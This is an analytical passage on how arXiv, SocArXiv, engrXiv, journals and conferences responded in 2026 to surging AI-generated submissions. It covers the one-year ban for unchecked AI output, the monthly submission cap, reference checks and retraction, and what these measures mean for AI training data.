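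arXiv points out that people without an endorsement can still publish on their own websites or in journals. For a sound paper by an unknown author, though, a personal website is a poor substitute, because few specialists would ever see it.

Submissions kept growing after the new rule came into force, and two months later, in March 2026, they passed 30,000 a month for the first time (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). They might have grown even faster without the rule.

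### A one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who post unchecked AI output. 404 Media quotes the condition, which is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what the model wrote. He gave two kinds of example:

- references to papers that don't exist;
- remarks that the model left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or an instruction to fill in a table with real numbers.

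Authors who break the rule lose access to arXiv for a year. Dietterich said that a peer-reviewed venue would have to accept each of their later papers before arXiv would. But in July Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv asks for peer review only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and usually stops asking after three such papers.

A detector's score isn't enough for a ban. Ha explains that a moderator has to flag the evidence, a section chair has to confirm it, and the authors can appeal. This protects people whose style software mistakes for AI writing. But the rule also catches carelessness more than fraud, since anyone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks the references leaves no such evidence.

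All co-authors normally share the penalty, because each of them takes responsibility for the whole paper. CERN Courier describes two exceptions:

- People whose names someone added without their knowledge are not responsible, and arXiv would generally report whoever added them to that person's institution.
- In a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted the paper, though it might suspend that person as well.

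Some researchers consider a one-year penalty too harsh for a first offence. An invented reference can slip into a paper whose results are sound, and it may have been a co-author's mistake. Dietterich replies that if the authors didn't check the model's output, nobody can trust anything else in the paper. That isn't true of every such paper, but moderators have only half a minute per paper, which is too little time to find out which ones are still sound.

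The more serious objection is about enforcement. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that thousands of manuscripts with invented references may reach arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. At an hour per case, 5,000 cases a year would occupy about three full-time people, and arXiv has nearly 30 staff in total. Richardson argues that if arXiv punishes only a few offenders, the rest have little reason to change.

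In a post that Economist Writing Every Day quotes, Sigurðsson answers that the penalty is meant to stop bad actors from trying again and again. Even if arXiv caught only 2 percent of offending papers, someone who posted 50 of them would have a 64 percent chance of a ban. Weak enforcement can therefore still remove the most prolific offenders, provided they can't return under another name. The endorsement rule makes returning harder, because every new name needs an endorser.

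Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban for a similar reason. She said science has plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them, and she expects the ban to affect mainly paper mills.

### Two papers a month

The earlier rules had not brought submissions under control by autumn 2026:

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
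| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

arXiv's September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. On 1 October, arXiv introduced a cap on submissions. Writing on arXiv's behalf, Boboris (2026) explains why in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went far beyond it. AI has removed that limit. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

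The exact terms decide whom the cap affects:

- Each person may make two new submissions per calendar month, in all subjects together, and may have three active at a time.
- Only the person who submits the paper uses up a slot. Co-authors don't.
- Rejected papers count, but papers that the author withdraws before arXiv announces them do not.
- New versions of an existing paper have a separate limit of one a week, which starts after the fifth version.

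Another reason, according to a statement by Dietterich quoted in Gault (2026), is that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers.

Avasthi argues that if a few authors cause the problem, arXiv should restrict those authors instead of capping everyone. The cap also applies equally in every subject, even though submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while total submissions doubled. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to plan around the limit, and so does a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. A rejected paper uses up half of the author's monthly allowance, so people may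 hold back unusual work that a moderator might turn down.

arXiv had tried the targeted approach, since moderators could already limit individuals at their discretion. A uniform rule saves them from deciding, and then defending, who is submitting too much. It also treats authors alike, which arXiv presents as a fair way to share out the volunteers' time.

Others, including Cutts (2026) in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, doubt that very high output is worth protecting. Most individual researchers will never have more than 24 papers to submit in a year. But some do publish that many, and several of them told Times Higher Education that there were explanations for their output (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

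The cap is also easy for groups to get around. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to have different members submit their papers, and arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. Avasthi notes that this works just as well for a paper mill. Solo authors can't do it, so the cap is strictest for them, honest or not. That may be part of what arXiv needs in mathematics, where single-author papers have become much more common, but it is hard on an independent researcher with three good papers.

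*What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* (Hahnel, 2026) makes the broader objection that an overloaded system doesn't prove that more publishing is bad. Hahnel founded the research repository Figshare and sees the same pressure there. He would rather make the status of every contribution visible, reward people who replicate and correct results, and have AI help authors check their work before they ask others to. These ideas would help readers more than a cap does, but none of them reduces the current backlog of papers waiting for a moderator.

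### What the October figure can and can't show

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap. That was 4.4 percent more than in September, so the cap clearly didn't produce a large immediate fall. But one month can't show whether it works.

The total would probably have risen anyway. Between September 2025 and September 2026, submissions grew about 3.7 percent a month on average, and another month at that rate would have brought them to about 41,900. The actual figure is within 1 percent of that. But growth was speeding up, and submissions vary from month to month, so nobody knows what the figure would have been without the cap.

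The cap could also help moderators without visibly reducing total submissions. Suppose 500 people each submitted six papers in September and tried to do the same in October. The cap would stop 2,000 of their October papers, or about 5 percent of all submissions. Fast growth in other submissions that month could hide the drop completely, even though moderators would have received 2,000 fewer papers from the people who cause them the most work.

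Some of the drop in submissions may only be a delay. An author with six finished papers can post two in October, two in November and two in December. That lowers October's total but not the three-month total. If the author instead combines the six into two longer papers, the drop is permanent. Telling these responses apart takes several months of data.

The per-author cap doesn't limit growth in submissions from additional authors, who account for most of the recent rise in mathematics. If 10,000 new authors each submit one paper, all of them stay within the limit.

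Moderators' workload would be a better measure of the cap's effect than the number of submissions. arXiv could publish how many people exceeded two papers a month before October, how long sound papers now wait, and how many support tickets it receives per thousand submissions. These figures would also help to address Avasthi's complaint that arXiv has promised to monitor and adjust the rule but has given no criteria for lifting it. arXiv would have learned even more by introducing the cap in half of its subjects first and comparing the two halves.

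### Smaller servers

SocArXiv, a volunteer-run preprint server for the social sciences, had no software that could recognise AI-generated papers and no way to sort submissions by subject. Every moderator looked at every submission, including each revised version. The server began to require an ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers, and temporarily stopped accepting papers about AI.

Pausing submissions by topic is a crude way to filter out AI-written papers. It can block a sociologist who spent a year studying how people use chatbots and wrote every word of the paper, and it misses chatbot-written papers on other subjects. The pause made sense only as an emergency measure, and only if papers about AI made up a large share of the junk.

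SocArXiv adopted a policy on the use of AI in March 2026. Price (2026) quotes its aims, which include keeping out fraud, reducing the volume of AI-generated text, lightening the moderators' workload and encouraging honest disclosure. The managers say they are happy to turn away work better suited to other servers, and name aiXiv, which accepts papers by language models. Readers can then tell roughly how a paper was produced from the server it appears on, provided that authors are honest about where their papers belong.

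The engineering server engrXiv (2025) reports that it posted nearly 1,200 preprints in 2025, up from about 640 in 2024, even though its moderators had become much stricter. From around the middle of the year, AI tools could write engineering papers that passed a casual glance, and moderators ended up declining roughly half of all submissions. If that share applied to the whole year, the server received about 2,400 papers. Some of the increase came from the server becoming better known, so engrXiv can't attribute all of it to AI.

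### What journals and conferences ask for

Journals and conferences can examine a paper for longer than a preprint server can, so they have more ways to control quality.

Disclosure is the most common requirement. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, has held since 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author and that authors must disclose how they used one. arXiv has similar rules. Gray's figures suggest that few authors comply. They have little reason to disclose AI use if they expect a referee to hold it against them. arXiv's ban avoids this problem because it punishes unchecked output whether or not the authors disclosed using AI.

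**Reference checks** use a program to look up each cited title and report those it can't find. They don't depend on authors disclosing AI use or on anyone guessing whether AI wrote the text. Human referees seldom catch invented references. The objection is again that authors may be misjudged, because the software also flags some real references. Journals can largely prevent this by asking authors for a copy of the cited work or a link to it before rejecting anything. Such a check would have caught many of the invented references at NeurIPS before acceptance, but it won't catch a real paper cited for something it doesn't contain.

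**Limits on papers from public datasets** address the formulaic health studies that Suchak's team described. Some publishers, including Frontiers and PLOS, now ask more of papers that use open health data. A journal could, for example, require authors to confirm the result in a second, independent dataset. In the earlier example, tests of 5,000 unrelated pairs produced about 250 positive results by chance. Only about 6 of those would appear again in the second dataset with the effect in the same direction. The second test would therefore remove most chance findings, but not errors that both datasets share. If income explains a link between diet and depression, the misleading link will appear in both. The requirement would also hurt researchers who study rare conditions, because a second dataset may not exist.

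**AI screening** can examine the argument itself, as the official AI reviews at AAAI-26 did. A journal could send authors such a report before involving referees, which would save time on both sides. But authors could run the same software first and revise until it finds nothing to criticise, so a clean report would gradually become less informative.

**Rules for reviewers** are the hardest to enforce. Many reviewers at ICML 2026 admitted breaking the rules on language models, and others may have broken them without admitting it. Bans on reviewers' AI use therefore have the same weakness that Richardson sees in arXiv's ban on authors.

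**Retraction** is the last step and often comes too late. In the sixteen months before Cureus retracted the bixonimania study, other authors could cite it and developers could collect it for training. arXiv has a similar problem because it treats announced papers as part of the permanent record. It can withdraw a paper that breaks its rules or note a concern in the comments field, but a program that collects only the text of papers would miss the note.

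Mathematics journals could ask for a formal proof along with the paper. The Leiden Declaration recommends this where feasible but doesn't make it a condition of publication. A strict rule would burden authors in fields where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions, since they would have to formalise those first. AI now does much of this work, so the burden is smaller than it was. Having a formal proof could let referees concentrate on whether the result is interesting, as Joyal hoped.

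### What each measure protects

The measures differ in what they protect, and in what they would do for the data that AI developers train on:

| Measure | Mainly protects | Also helps | Effect on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review first | Moderators' time | Finding sound work | Small, as authors can post elsewhere |
| Endorsement | Moderators' time | Truth of the record | Small, for the same reason |
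| One-year ban | Truth of the record | Moderators' time | Keeps some invented references off one site |
| Monthly cap | Moderators' time | Finding sound work | Reduces quantity regardless of quality |
| Disclosure | Readers' ability to judge a paper | Truth of the record | Could label AI text, if authors complied |
| Reference checks | Truth of the record | Referees' time | Removes some false entries |
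| Second dataset | Truth of the record | Finding sound work | Removes many chance findings |
| AI screening | Referees' time | Truth of the record | Removes some errors |
| Retraction | Truth of the record | Finding sound work | None on models that already exist |
| Formal proof | Truth of the record | Referees' time | Adds checked proofs |

arXiv's stated reasons concern its moderators, fairness to other authors and whether readers can trust a paper. These are all forms of knowledge loss, and it would be unfair to criticise the rules for failing to prevent model collapse. But anyone who expects them to protect future models as well will probably be disappointed.

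If arXiv rejects a paper, its author can still post it on a personal website, a university repository or another server, where a developer who trains models on the open web may collect it. That copy may lack the date, subject category and named submitter that arXiv would have recorded, which a developer could use to decide how far to trust the paper.

Preprints would also make up only a small share of a model's training data. If a paper has 10,000 tokens, a year of submissions at the September rate comes to about 5 billion tokens, or 0.03 percent of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained its third Llama model. Halving the number of preprints would hardly affect a model's average loss. It could matter in a narrow specialty, where a model may have only a few papers to learn from, but a monthly cap is just as likely to keep out the only sound paper there as a worthless one.

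The cap doesn't distinguish between good and bad synthetic data either. Someone who used AI to find ten correct proofs, each with a Lean certificate, can submit only two of them in a month, even though the other eight would also be good training data. Holding them back makes sense as a way to save moderators' time, but not as a way to improve future models.

Some of the critics' proposals would improve training data more than the rules the critics oppose. Avasthi suggests that authors attach records of their work, such as raw data, code, version histories and an account of what AI tools did. Servers could then post well-documented papers quickly and examine the others more closely. Hahnel wants each contribution to carry a visible record of its status. If these records were machine-readable, developers could keep replicated or formally checked papers in their training data and leave out retracted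 ones.

Avasthi argues that honest researchers can easily provide a convincing trail of research records, and that faking one is much harder at scale. That is plausible for experiments, where a server could ask for the original instrument files. It is doubtful for theory and for analyses of public data, because the AI agent that writes the paper can also produce the code, the notes and a believable revision history. For those papers, the server would have to run the code or check the proof.
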